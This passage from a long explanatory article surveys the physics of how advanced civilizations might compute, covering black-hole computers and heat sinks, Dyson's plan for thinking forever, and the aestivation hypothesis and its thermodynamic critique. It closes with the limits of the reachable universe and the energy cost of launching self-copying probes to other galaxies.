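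Neither result would point clearly to black holes. Stray signals would also stop if a civilization died out or switched to cables, and living planets might be rarer in the inner galaxy because exploding stars are more common there. Gravity could provide better evidence. If the Earth collapsed into a black hole, the hole would be 9 millimetres in radius but would pull on the Sun as strongly as before. A planet whose light vanished while its gravity remained would be much harder to explain without a black hole.

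### Running a program on a black hole

Vidal lists many possible uses for black holes: as power sources, waste dumps, starship engines, physics experiments, telescopes and computers, and perhaps as a way to outlive the stars. Some of these don't need a black hole. The Sun's gravity, for example, focuses light beyond 550 au, although a black hole would make a stronger lens.

To find the limits of a black-hole computer, Lloyd imagined squeezing the one-kilogram ultimate laptop until it collapsed. The resulting black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres. It could store about 4.8 petabytes and perform as many operations per second as the original laptop. But black holes give off heat, called Hawking radiation, and one this small would be at 1.2 × 10^23 K. It would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could do that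 many in 10 nanoseconds without being destroyed.

Using such a computer would take three steps:

1. *Load the program.* The builders arrange the matter that forms the hole so that it encodes the program and data.
2. *Let the hole run.* Its internal dynamics transform the information.
3. *Read the answer.* The builders collect the Hawking radiation and work out the result from patterns in it.

This works only if evaporation preserves information. Reilly and Lloyd assume that it does, and calculate that half of a black hole's energy is available for computing. A hole of mass M has energy Mc², and its temperature times its entropy is Mc²/2, which leaves Mc²/2 of free energy. The other half drives random fluctuations in the radiation.

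The radiation looks completely random at first. No one can extract a result until half the hole's lifetime has passed, and doing so requires measuring all the radiation emitted up to that point. Reilly and Lloyd cite arguments that a black hole scrambles information much as a good cipher does, so decoding the radiation might take an enormous computation of its own. The owner would also have to catch neutrinos, which pass through almost everything.

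Errors are another obstacle. Over its lifetime, a black hole of mass M performs a number of operations proportional to M⁴, but it can store entropy proportional only to M². To hold the entropy that errors create, it needs an error rate below roughly (m/M)², where m is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10^-8 kilograms. That is about 5 × 10^-16 per operation for a one-kilogram hole and 5 × 10^-28 for a thousand-tonne hole. Reilly and Lloyd also find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone could program a black hole and decode its output.

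### Storage against speed

Dvali and Osmanov (2023) are more optimistic. In *Black holes as tools for quantum computing by advanced extraterrestrial civilizations*, they argue that any sufficiently advanced civilization would end up using black holes because nothing else of the same size can store as much information. Other objects, which they call saturons, follow a similar rule for storage capacity and may be easier to make. But packing a saturon with as much information as a black hole of its size would turn it into a black hole.

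Black holes that store more information take longer to read. The bits in a black hole differ from one another by very little energy, so storing them takes little energy, but smaller energy differences take longer to read. Dvali and Osmanov find that the reading time is about as long as the hole takes to lose half its mass. Memory grows as the square of mass and reading time as its cube. If a civilization divided the mass of one hole among ten equal smaller ones, it would have a tenth of the memory but could read it in a thousandth of the time. Dvali and Osmanov therefore expect civilizations to make many microscopic holes instead of a few large ones.

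| Mass of the hole | Memory (bits) | Bits per kilogram | Temperature (K) | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 3.8 × 10^16 | 3.8 × 10^16 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^-19 seconds |
| 1,000 tonnes | 3.8 × 10^28 | 3.8 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1 second |
| 1 million tonnes | 3.8 × 10^34 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 30 years |
| The Sun | 1.5 × 10^77 | 8 × 10^46 | 6 × 10^-8 | 2 × 10^67 years |
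| 1 billion Suns | 1.5 × 10^95 | 8 × 10^55 | 6 × 10^-17 | 2 × 10^94 years |

The argument concerns memory for a given size, and the result is different for a given mass. Lloyd's ordinary matter, with one bit in each atomic nucleus, would hold about 260 times as many bits per kilogram as a thousand-tonne black hole. A hole would have to weigh about 260,000 tonnes to hold more per kilogram, and reading it would then take months. Small holes compare better on speed. If someone could program it, a thousand-tonne hole could perform as many operations in its one-second lifetime as the same mass of Lloyd's ordinary matter would in about a thousand years.

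Small holes would also be hard to make. A star's core can collapse under its own weight, but matter with only the mass of a small hole resists being squeezed. Dvali and Osmanov expect civilizations to collide particles at extremely high energies instead. Each thousand-tonne hole would take at least 9 × 10^22 joules to make, so the Dyson swarm in the opening example could make at most about 4,400 per second.

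These computers would also radiate strongly. A thousand-tonne black hole shines with about a six-thousandth of the Sun's power, and its radiation includes every kind of particle light enough for it to emit. Dvali and Osmanov calculate that IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, could detect such computers if there were enough of them. Vidal and colleagues note that no known natural process forms black holes of this mass, so finding one would suggest that someone had made it.

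### A heat sink colder than the sky

Large black holes can instead absorb waste heat. A black hole with the Sun's mass is about 44 million times colder than the CMB. In principle, each joule of heat dropped into this cold sink, as Gurses describes it, could allow 44 million times as many bit erasures as a joule radiated into the open sky.

A real machine would gain far less, because the energy needed to erase a bit depends on how cold its radiator is. A machine that sends heat into the hole from a radiator at 2 K needs the Landauer energy for 2 K to erase each bit, however cold the hole is. A much colder radiator emits almost no heat. A radiator at twice the temperature of a Sun-mass hole could send the hole enough heat for roughly 10,000 erasures per second at most. For radiators well above 2.725 K, the open sky works nearly as well as the hole and is available everywhere.

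*Life under a black sun* (2016) examines how a civilization could get energy from the temperature difference between a black hole and the cosmic microwave background (CMB). The Earth takes in energy from a hot Sun and releases heat to a cold sky. A planet near a black hole could do the opposite, taking energy from the CMB and sending its waste heat into the hole. A shell built around the hole could work the same way.

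The power would be tiny. A Sun-mass hole absorbs only about 2.3 kilowatts of the CMB, even though its gravity bends extra radiation inward, and an ideal shell around it could do about 240 watts of useful work. A hole of a billion solar masses would support 10^18 times as much, still less than a millionth of the Sun's output. The arrangement would stop working once the sky became colder than the hole, which *That is not dead which can eternal lie* puts at 520 billion years from now for a hole of that size. It might also reveal its owners, since *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* notes that a machine colder than the CMB would look like a dark patch in the microwave sky.

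### Power from falling matter

Energy from matter falling into black holes is the best established of these benefits, because astronomers can already observe its release. Gas spiralling into a hole heats up and radiates away part of its mass as energy. According to Gurses, it releases 5.7% of its mass if the hole isn't spinning and up to 32% if the hole spins as fast as infalling gas can make it. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass. A fast-spinning hole also stores up to 29% of its mass as rotational energy, and the physicist Roger Penrose showed how to extract it.

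A civilization that stayed home could make its fuel last up to 45 times as long by using a black hole instead of fusion. But the black hole would also make distant fuel more valuable, since each imported kilogram would yield up to 45 times as much energy.

Vidal accepts much of Smart's case for black holes but expects civilizations that use them to be visible. In an X-ray binary, a star loses gas to a dense companion, which is sometimes a black hole. Vidal counted 18 such systems with black holes and suggested that some might be civilizations feeding a star to a machine. Evidence for this could include signs that something regulates the flow of gas, or a black hole lighter than three Suns. Vidal admits that the systems may all be natural, since gas falls onto dense objects throughout the universe.

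Vidal also considers the objection, based on Smart's view, that efficient civilizations might use black holes so small that looking for them would be like looking from Earth for nanotechnology on the Moon. Vidal replies that a civilization can become more efficient and still use more energy, especially where energy is plentiful.

### Slow time near a black hole

Time passes more slowly near a black hole than far from it. Suppose a computer hovers above a hole that isn't spinning, at a distance from the centre 1% greater than the hole's radius. Its clock runs at a tenth of the normal speed, so it completes one year of work in ten years of outside time. The background radiation that reaches it is also ten times hotter, at about 27 K.

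The slowing of time near a black hole is more useful to someone waiting for an answer. A computer's owner could leave it far from the hole, spend one year close to the hole and come back to ten years of results. This is the forward time travel on Smart's list. It shortens the owner's wait but adds no computing, and it depends on a machine that stays outside and uses matter and energy there. Hovering that close to the hole would also take a powerful engine. On a stable orbit around a hole that isn't spinning, clocks run at most 29% slower than clocks far away.

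Vidal mentions "hypercomputers", which would use a rotating black hole to solve problems that no ordinary computer can. A computer outside the hole would work forever, while its user would fall in and receive the result in a finite time. The outside computer would need unlimited supplies.

A civilization that entered a black hole may have little time to do anything there. In general relativity, anyone who enters a non-spinning hole as heavy as the Sun reaches the centre within about 15 microseconds. For a hole of a billion solar masses, the limit is a little over four hours. Vidal cites a proposal that stable orbits might exist inside supermassive holes, but no signal could get out to confirm it. Smart's phrase "black-hole-like" could include a destination that avoids these problems, though nobody has described one in enough detail to test.

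### Why leave other matter unused?

Even if a black hole were a perfect computer, its density would explain only why a civilization took up little space. The civilization would still have good reason to bring matter to the hole from other stars. Because memory grows as the square of mass, merging two equal holes would give up to twice as much memory as keeping them apart, and each added star would increase memory by more than the one before. The argument for compression assumes instead that extra matter soon stops being worth collecting. A civilization that preferred small, fast holes would need a steady supply of energy to replace them as they evaporated.

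Large black holes don't fit the trend towards greater density either. As a hole's mass grows, its memory increases but its average density falls. A hole of a billion solar masses has about a fiftieth of the density of water.

A civilization could turn inward and still send out probes and backups that need few resources, as *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes. Smart's reply is partly ethical. He argues that civilizations are so far apart, and turn inward so quickly, that they could only send one-way messages or probes. A civilization that received them would learn from the sender and become more like it, so the two would have less to offer each other if they later merged. Smart suggests that every advanced civilization might therefore consider it wrong to send them. This is a version of the zoo hypothesis, in which advanced civilizations deliberately leave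 younger ones alone.

The ethical argument gives a civilization a reason not to influence others, but mining a lifeless system doesn't necessarily influence anyone. A defender could answer that using up such a system might prevent a future civilization from arising there. That concern applies to planets where life could begin, but not to stars too short-lived for life or to gas between the stars. The argument also assumes that civilizations will eventually turn inward and merge, so it can't be independent evidence that they will.

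A defender could also argue that civilizations turn inward too quickly to spread. If the change took a few centuries, a civilization would have turned inward long before its probes crossed the galaxy. But self-copying probes launched before the change could keep spreading without their makers for millions of years, unless someone had built them to stop.

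## Whether it pays to wait for a colder universe

A civilization can also get colder surroundings by staying where it is and waiting. The cosmic microwave background (CMB) cools as the universe expands, and erasing a bit releases less heat into a colder sky. If a joule of stored fuel will be enough to erase far more bits in the distant future, a civilization might do best to gather fuel now and compute very little until then.

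### Dyson's plan for thinking forever

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson asked whether living things with limited energy could have an unlimited number of thoughts. He assumed that consciousness depends on a creature's structure, not its material, so life could move into colder and slower bodies. A copy of a creature at half the absolute temperature would think half as fast but notice no difference.

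In Dyson's model each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy, so a thought at half the temperature takes half the energy. Thoughts also come half as often, so the creature's power use falls to a quarter. Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, restate Dyson's plan as requiring an infinite number of thoughts, which is proportional to the integral of temperature over time, and a finite amount of energy, which is proportional to the integral of temperature squared over time. A temperature that falls as 1/t meets both conditions.

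The difficulty is getting rid of heat. A radiator with a fixed number of electrons can emit power at most in proportion to T³, while the creature produces heat in proportion to T². Below some temperature, the radiator can't emit heat as fast as the creature produces it. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, thinking only part of the time but radiating heat continuously. If the fraction of time it spends thinking falls in proportion to temperature, its average heat output also falls as T³.

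With hibernation, the plan works if temperature falls as 1/t^p, where p is more than 1/3 and at most 1/2. In Dyson's example, p is 3/8 and the number of thoughts grows as the fourth root of time, so a society has to last 16 times as long to double its total experience. But a society as complex as present humanity could live forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

### A lowest temperature for the sky

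Dyson's plan works only if the sky keeps cooling towards absolute zero. In the late 1990s astronomers found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the cause is a constant energy of empty space (a cosmological constant), nothing that happens beyond a horizon about 18 billion light-years away can ever affect us. Quantum theory predicts that a detector inside such a horizon registers faint thermal radiation. Its temperature, the *de Sitter temperature*, is ħH/2πk, where H is the expansion rate, or about 2.7 × 10^-30 K.

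Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that hibernation fails in such a universe. No creature can run below the de Sitter temperature without a refrigerator, so every thought requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite energy supply allows only a finite number of thoughts. The de Sitter radiation can't serve as fuel either, because cooling a body enough for the radiation to warm it takes more free energy than the warming provides. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson for the conclusion that the plan doesn't work if the acceleration continues.

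Krauss and Starkman also argued that life must end in any universe that expands forever. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and every clock eventually breaks, with nobody awake to repair it. A finite system also has a finite number of states, which limits how many different computations it can do.

Freese and Kinney dispute this wider claim. If the energy driving the acceleration weakens with time, the horizon grows and its radiation cools. In many models, it cools fast enough for Dyson's plan to work. They suggest that the growing horizon would also give the system new low-energy states, though they call this speculative. They accept that a finite system can store only a finite number of memories.

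This debate is about whether computation can continue forever. Krauss and Starkman expect the limits they describe to matter only after 10^50 to 10^100 years, so a civilization that only wants as much computing as it can get would still have plenty of time.

### The aestivation hypothesis

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković considered such a civilization in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They call the waiting aestivation, the biological term for sleeping through a hot season. They calculate that the CMB will cool to the de Sitter temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. Since the minimum energy needed to erase a bit (the Landauer limit) is proportional to temperature, a joule saved until then could erase up to 10^30 times as many bits as it could today.

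Dormant civilizations also have a reason to wake up because the sky will eventually stop cooling. If it cooled forever, they could always do more computation by waiting longer, so they would never use their resources. Sandberg and colleagues call this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

Their hypothesis makes six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than humanity.
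2. These civilizations can expand over large volumes and control what is in them.
3. They have solved their internal coordination problems.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is mostly invisible.

The second assumption means that these civilizations expand before they aestivate. They gather raw material from a large volume and leave machines to guard it, which might, for example, stop newcomers from launching self-copying probes. A civilization could aestivate without expanding, but it would leave the rest of the universe open to civilizations that don't wait.

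Sandberg and colleagues give three reasons a civilization might be willing to wait. Minds that run as software could pause and experience no delay. An old civilization would also have learned most of what it could from the young universe, and one that had made itself safe would have little reason to value the present much more than the future.

Waiting wastes some resources. A typical star radiates about 0.07% of its mass over its lifetime, which matters little to a civilization that can later turn the remaining mass into energy. For one that could use only fusion, the same starlight would be about a tenth of the star's usable energy. Forum commenters discussing *That is not dead which can eternal lie* objected that even a small share of a galaxy's energy is an enormous amount. A sleeping civilization would still have reason to collect starlight, gas and stray stars while it waited, and astronomers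 might notice this activity.

### How large the gain would be

The factor of 10^30 applies only to a machine at the lowest possible temperature, and a machine heats up as it computes. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a civilization that controls a supercluster and radiates its heat from a sphere 163 million light-years in radius. The more slowly it uses its energy, the colder it runs, so using the same energy over 10,000 times as long allows ten times as many erasures.

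The table shows three versions of this civilization, all with the same store of energy. The last column compares each with erasing bits at today's sky temperature.

| Version | Temperature (K) | Power (watts) | Duration (years) | Erasures | Gain over 2.725 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes before protons decay | 7.6 × 10^-6 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 10^33 | 2 × 10^90 | 360,000 |
| "More realistic" | 10^-8 | 10^10 | 5.7 × 10^44 | 10^93 | 270 million |
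| Coldest | about 10^-30 | about 10^-75 | about 10^130 | 10^115 | about 10^30 |

For the first version, Sandberg and colleagues give 10^80 erasures, but their own figures for power, time and temperature imply about 2 × 10^90.

They consider the second version more realistic because below about 10^-8 K most errors come from quantum tunnelling, which cooling doesn't prevent. The sky will be that cold in a few hundred billion years. The civilization, spread across a supercluster, would then run on about as much power as one large power station produces. Its 10^93 erasures are 270 million times as many as the same energy would allow today, far short of a 10^30-fold gain. The civilization would also need matter that lasts for 5.7 × 10^44 years. If protons decay after something like 10^34 years, the gain would be closer to the one in the first row.

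The coldest version would also have trouble shedding heat. Krauss and Starkman note that a radiator works badly once the wavelength of its radiation is much longer than the radiator itself. At 10^-30 K, typical wavelengths would be about a thousand times the width of the supercluster. Even if the ordinary radiation formula held, the computer would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure while the heat escaped.

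A compact machine gains little from waiting unless it runs extremely slowly. At 10^-8 K, a sphere the size of the Earth could radiate only enough heat for about three million bit erasures per second.

### The reply: erasing a bit takes a bit of negentropy

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting rests on a mistake about which resource a computer uses up. They say a computer uses up negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the amount by which the computer's entropy can still rise, and in their account erasing one bit takes one bit of it whatever the temperature of the sky.

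The simplest store of negentropy is a blank memory. A machine can swap a faulty bit for a blank one in a reversible step that releases no heat. Anything out of equilibrium, such as a litre of water at 350 K and another at 300 K, can serve the same purpose less directly.

1. Heat flows from the warm litre to the cool one through an ideal engine, which produces work.
2. The work drives a machine that pumps entropy out of the computer's memory and into the cool litre.
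3. The process stops when both litres are at 325 K.

By then the water has absorbed about 2.6 × 10^24 bits. The sky played no part, so its temperature made no difference.

When Bennett and colleagues tried to build a model in which waiting would be worthwhile, they had to give the civilization a very unusual store that can supply a great deal of work but absorb almost no entropy. All the entropy from erased bits then has to go into the sky, which absorbs more entropy per joule when it is colder. They argue that real civilizations have many other places to put entropy, because today's universe is full of things that are far from equilibrium with one another.

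But would using these stores now leave a civilization with less for later? One example is a civilization with one joule of work stored in a battery, a large and perfectly insulated rock at 300 K, and a sky that will cool from 3 K to 0.03 K.

| Use of the joule | Erasures now | Erasures later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the heat into the 3 K sky | 3.5 × 10^22 | 0 | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| Wait, then release it into the 0.03 K sky | 0 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
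| Release it into the rock now, and from the rock into the 0.03 K sky later | 3.5 × 10^20 | 3.5 × 10^24, less the 3.5 × 10^20 already made | 3.5 × 10^24 |

The last two rows have the same total. Putting the heat into the rock uses some negentropy but loses no energy, and the colder sky can still absorb that energy later. Only the civilization that radiates its heat into the warm sky loses anything, because it can't get the heat back. In his blog post about the critique, *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson writes that there is no "penalty for early withdrawal".

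In this example, though, the early erasures are only a ten-thousandth of the total. A civilization loses nothing by starting now, but it would still do most of its computing after the universe had cooled.

Colder places to put waste heat would allow more early computing, and the coldest large ones are black holes. Converting the Sun's whole mass into heat and releasing it into today's sky would allow about 7 × 10^69 bit erasures. A black hole of the same mass can hold 1.5 × 10^77 bits, about 20 million times as many. In the mailing-list discussion *for the fermi paradox fans*, Hanson (2014) suggested that the time needed to build large black holes and extract energy from them is the strongest limit on when civilizations will use their negentropy.

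Bennett and colleagues also reject the claim that cooling a computer must waste energy. A refrigerator uses negentropy to create a temperature difference, but an ideal engine can recover that negentropy when the cold part warms up again. Cold hardware makes fewer errors, which is a reason to cool computers now but not necessarily to wait for a colder universe.

### When waiting does pay

Bennett and colleagues calculate how many bits a civilization can still erase once it has used up every temperature difference within its own matter. All of that matter is then at a single temperature, T_R, and only the sky is colder, at temperature T.

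1. When the matter cools by a small amount dT_R, it gives up heat C dT_R, where C is its heat capacity.
2. An ideal engine turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of this heat into work.
3. Adding up the work until the matter is as cold as the sky gives C(T_R − T − T ln(T_R/T)).
4. Each erasure needs kT ln 2 of work, so the number of erasures is

N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

A kilogram of rock has a heat capacity of roughly 1,000 joules per kelvin, so C/(k ln 2) is about 10^26. The formula treats heat capacity as constant, which is not true of real rock at low temperatures, but it shows the effect of the sky. For a rock at 300 K:

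- With the sky at 3 K, T_R/T is 100. The bracket is 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4, and N is about 10^28.
- With the sky at 0.03 K, T_R/T is 10,000. The bracket is 10,000 − 1 − 9.2 = 9,990, and N is about 10^30.

Waiting lets the civilization erase about 106 times as many bits. Most of the gain comes from the hundredfold drop in the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and the rest comes from the engine's higher efficiency.

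A civilization that cools the rock to 3 K straight away can't make up the difference by cooling it further as the sky cools. If it runs the engine each time the sky has cooled by another 37%, it reaches 0.03 K in ten rounds, which together add only 1.2 to the first 94.4. A hundred smaller rounds over the same range add 0.1. In a smaller round, less heat flows and the engine turns a smaller fraction of it into work, so halving the size of the rounds roughly halves their combined yield.

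Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the civilization controls all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop that matter from leaking heat into space, and has used up all the differences within it. Today's universe, with hot stars in cold space, is very far from meeting either condition. The same reasoning applies to any activity that uses negentropy, including moving matter to make galaxy-sized works of art.

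### A reason to take even inert matter

A civilization whose possessions had all reached the same temperature could still compute without waiting if it found more matter. Bennett and colleagues suggest using that matter to build a large insulated container containing only CMB radiation. The trapped radiation is colder than the civilization's other possessions, so an engine can run between the two and move the entropy of erased bits into the container. Because the container is closed, it retains the heat, which the civilization can release when the sky outside is colder.

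The containers would have to be huge, because radiation at 2.725 K holds so little energy. A cubic container would have to be about 37 kilometres on each side to absorb one joule without its temperature rising by more than a tenth. Walls made of the thin film Garrett proposes for cold computers would weigh about 40,000 tonnes, and film that thin would insulate poorly. Larger containers need less wall for each joule, but the scheme could still use a great deal of matter.

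The matter for the walls can be cold and useless as fuel. It has thermodynamic value only because the expansion of the universe cools the sky. Bennett and colleagues conclude that this gives a civilization an extra reason to take control of as much of the universe as possible. A civilization also has a reason to do so early, because stars and other warm objects that nobody controls are already losing heat to a sky that is much warmer than it will be later.

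### Where the dispute stands

Hanson made his objection in a mailing-list discussion with Sandberg three years before *That is not dead which can eternal lie* came out. He argued that free energy, if used carefully, erases the same number of bits over a wide range of temperatures. Sandberg (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, answered by asking how anyone could reversibly put a bit into the CMB, since nobody can get the radiation back. He accepted that a civilization could use other stores, such as a pool of angular momentum, but suspected that making them would take more free energy now than in the colder future. Hanson replied that a machine would swap the bit for one of known value in a store of negentropy, and that the CMB is in effect a large store of this kind.

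Sandberg later confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarized his argument fairly. He and his two co-authors also helped by email but did not endorse the critique's model. None of the three seems to have published a full rebuttal. In an 80,000 Hours interview about his planned book *Grand Futures*, Sandberg still mentioned contracts to wake someone in a trillion years, but only as an example of a very long-term agreement.

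Others now treat the hypothesis as contested. Wiblin and Harris presented it in *Where are the aliens?* (2018), a podcast interview with Sandberg, and in April 2019 added a note that the new paper strongly disputed it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026) mentions criticism of the hypothesis on thermodynamic and opportunity-cost grounds.

Bennett and colleagues have the better argument on the thermodynamics. A civilization with other places to put its entropy loses nothing by computing now, as long as it keeps its heat. The aestivation argument still gives a reason not to radiate that heat into a warm sky, which could matter a great deal because a joule released into a much colder sky allows many more bit erasures.

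This advice may be impossible to follow, because the heat would have to stay in place for hundreds of billions of years and no known insulation could hold it that long. Bennett and colleagues warn that both sides treat the sky as an unlimited heat sink, although a finite region contains only a finite amount of radiation. If that matters at very low temperatures, it could undermine both arguments.

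Hanson gives two further reasons to start early. A civilization has to stay active enough to notice and resist attackers. And a reversible computer loses less negentropy to friction on each step when it runs slowly, so it should use all the time it has. But a civilization that expects to last 10^34 years gives up only about one part in 10^22 of its time by sleeping for a trillion years. Errors also limit how slowly the computer should run, because they build up while it waits. If they occur at a steady rate, the best speed is the one at which friction and error correction use equal amounts of negentropy.

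The choice between expansion and compression depends more on how much computing a civilization gains by waiting than on when it wakes. Sandberg and colleagues note that if waiting multiplied computing by 10^30, the Earth's mass could power more computing than the whole observable universe could today. A civilization with modest goals could then stay home. At the more realistic 10^-8 K, the Earth's mass could power about as much computing as 800 Suns could today, and a civilization with larger goals would soon want more. Sandberg and colleagues also consider staying home risky, because a rival might expand and take everything else while the civilization slept.

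## How much more computing expansion would buy

A civilization that kept expanding forever could still collect only a limited amount of matter, because the universe's expansion is carrying most galaxies away too fast for any probe to catch. The number of galaxies within reach falls every year.

### Why the reachable universe is finite

Galaxies outside our small group move apart as the space between them grows. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) expects these distances eventually to double every 12 billion years. On a map that stretches along with space, each galaxy keeps its place. A beam of light keeps its speed while the map doubles in size, so in each 12-billion-year period it crosses half as much of the map as in the one before. A half plus a quarter plus an eighth, and so on, never adds up to more than one, so the beam never passes a certain point on the map. For light that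 leaves the Earth today, that point is now 16.5 billion light-years away.

The sphere inside this limit contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. According to Davis (2025), in *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics*, the light we receive from galaxies now crossing the limit has been stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength. We will keep receiving light emitted long ago by galaxies beyond the limit, but nothing we send will ever reach them.

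Gravity holds some galaxies together despite the expansion of space. The Milky Way belongs to a bound group of 55, and in about 150 billion years these will be the only galaxies a civilization here could reach. The others will become permanently unreachable, though a short delay in setting out would lose few of them. Ord estimates that about three galaxies a year pass out of reach. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies now reachable, a billion years about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%. A year's delay would therefore make up for the loss if it made the probes faster by one part in five billion.

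A civilization has a reason to send probes long before its computers are as good as they could be, because it can improve the computers at any time but can't recover a galaxy that has left its reach.

The limit exists only if the expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that even if dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, differed moderately from a constant, only a finite number of galaxies would be reachable. *Testing ΛCDM versus dynamical dark energy in one year* (2026) reports that current data differ from a constant dark energy by 3.8 standard deviations, and forecasts that a year of supernova observations could raise this to 5.9 if the current best fit is right. Such a result would show that dark energy changes, but not that the acceleration will ever stop.

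### How much matter is within reach

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* estimates the mass available to civilizations with probes of different speeds. The table compares these masses, in kilograms, with the mass of a region 100 megaparsecs (326 million light-years) in radius, which represents a supercluster.

| | Supercluster | Probes at 50% of light speed | Probes at 80% | Probes at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
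| Farthest distance (billion light-years) | 0.33 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| Planets and other solid matter | 3.9 × 10^42 | 7.5 × 10^45 | 5.0 × 10^46 | 2.7 × 10^47 |
| Stars and their remnants | 2.7 × 10^45 | 5.2 × 10^48 | 3.5 × 10^49 | 1.9 × 10^50 |
| Black holes | 8.3 × 10^43 | 1.6 × 10^47 | 1.0 × 10^48 | 5.7 × 10^48 |
| Gas within galaxies | 8.7 × 10^44 | 1.7 × 10^48 | 1.1 × 10^49 | 6.0 × 10^49 |
| Gas between galaxies | 4.7 × 10^46 | 8.9 × 10^49 | 5.9 × 10^50 | 3.2 × 10^51 |
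| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10^47 | 5.4 × 10^50 | 3.6 × 10^51 | 1.9 × 10^52 |
| Total | 3.3 × 10^47 | 6.3 × 10^50 | 4.2 × 10^51 | 2.3 × 10^52 |
| Gain over the supercluster | 1 | 1,900 | 12,700 | about 70,000 |

Speed matters so much partly because volume grows with the cube of distance. These probes also coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. A probe launched at half the speed of light gets only about a quarter as far as light would. If it stopped to refuel and speed up again, it could get about half as far as light and reach roughly eight times the volume.

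The gain of 70,000 is a ratio of volumes, calculated as if matter had the same average density everywhere. Real superclusters are denser, and elsewhere the same paper uses a density 20 times the average, which would cut the gain to about 3,400. But the right comparison depends on where a civilization would otherwise have stopped. If it stayed in a group like ours, it would have 55 galaxies instead of billions. If it would otherwise have stayed beside one Sun-like star, expanding at 99% of light speed would give it about 9 × 10^19 times as much mass in stars.

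Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up more than 98% of the total, and Ord doubts that anyone could use either. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, explain that dark matter particles might release energy by annihilating one another, but they are so sparse and interact so weakly that gathering them would be a huge engineering problem. Even then, dark matter could serve only as fuel, since nobody knows how to build anything from it. Ćirković and Radujkov also rule out dark energy as a source of power.

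Stars make up about 0.8% of the mass, and solid matter about a thousandth of 1%. Solid matter is the easiest to build with, and the reachable amount still equals the mass of 4.5 × 10^22 Earths. Leaving out the unusable matter doesn't change the gain from expansion, because it reduces the supply at home by the same proportion.

### What it would cost to launch

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the energy a civilization would need to send probes to every reachable galaxy. The plan has five stages.

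1. *Build a power source.* Machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm. They start with one square kilometre of solar panels, and each batch of new collectors provides power to mine the next. At five years per cycle, they use up the planet in about 31 years.
2. *Make the probes.* Each carries a replicator, a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. Armstrong and Sandberg assume it weighs 30 grams, because a one-gram acorn can already build a tree that makes more acorns. They also consider a 500-tonne replicator, based on a cautious design from 1980.
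3. *Launch them.* Electromagnetic guns or lasers stay behind and provide the speed, so the probes don't have to carry fuel for this stage.
4. *Slow down.* Nobody is waiting at the other end to stop the probe, so it carries a rocket, which makes up nearly all its mass.
5. *Spread out.* The replicator lands on an asteroid or planet, builds another swarm and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy.

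The probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping from galaxy to galaxy, so two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. The table gives the energy and time the launches require. The times assume that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output, that all of this power goes into launching, and that the launcher wastes half of it.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies targeted | Probes | Energy given to probes (joules) | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 tonnes |
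|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10^29 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10^30 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10^29, including fuel | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The galaxy counts are lower than Ord's because they include only bright galaxies.

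Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest. The fission rocket has to turn 90% of the theoretically available energy into thrust. By their formula, halving its efficiency would multiply the launch mass by about 300. That would still be feasible, since the launch would take about six days instead of half an hour.

Dust could be a much bigger problem. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about 31 probes must set out for each of the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. This number grows exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as many large grains, the same formula gives hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy. Slower probes are safer, and shielding might help, but the estimate doesn't include any.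 The replicator would also have to work after billions of years in space, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

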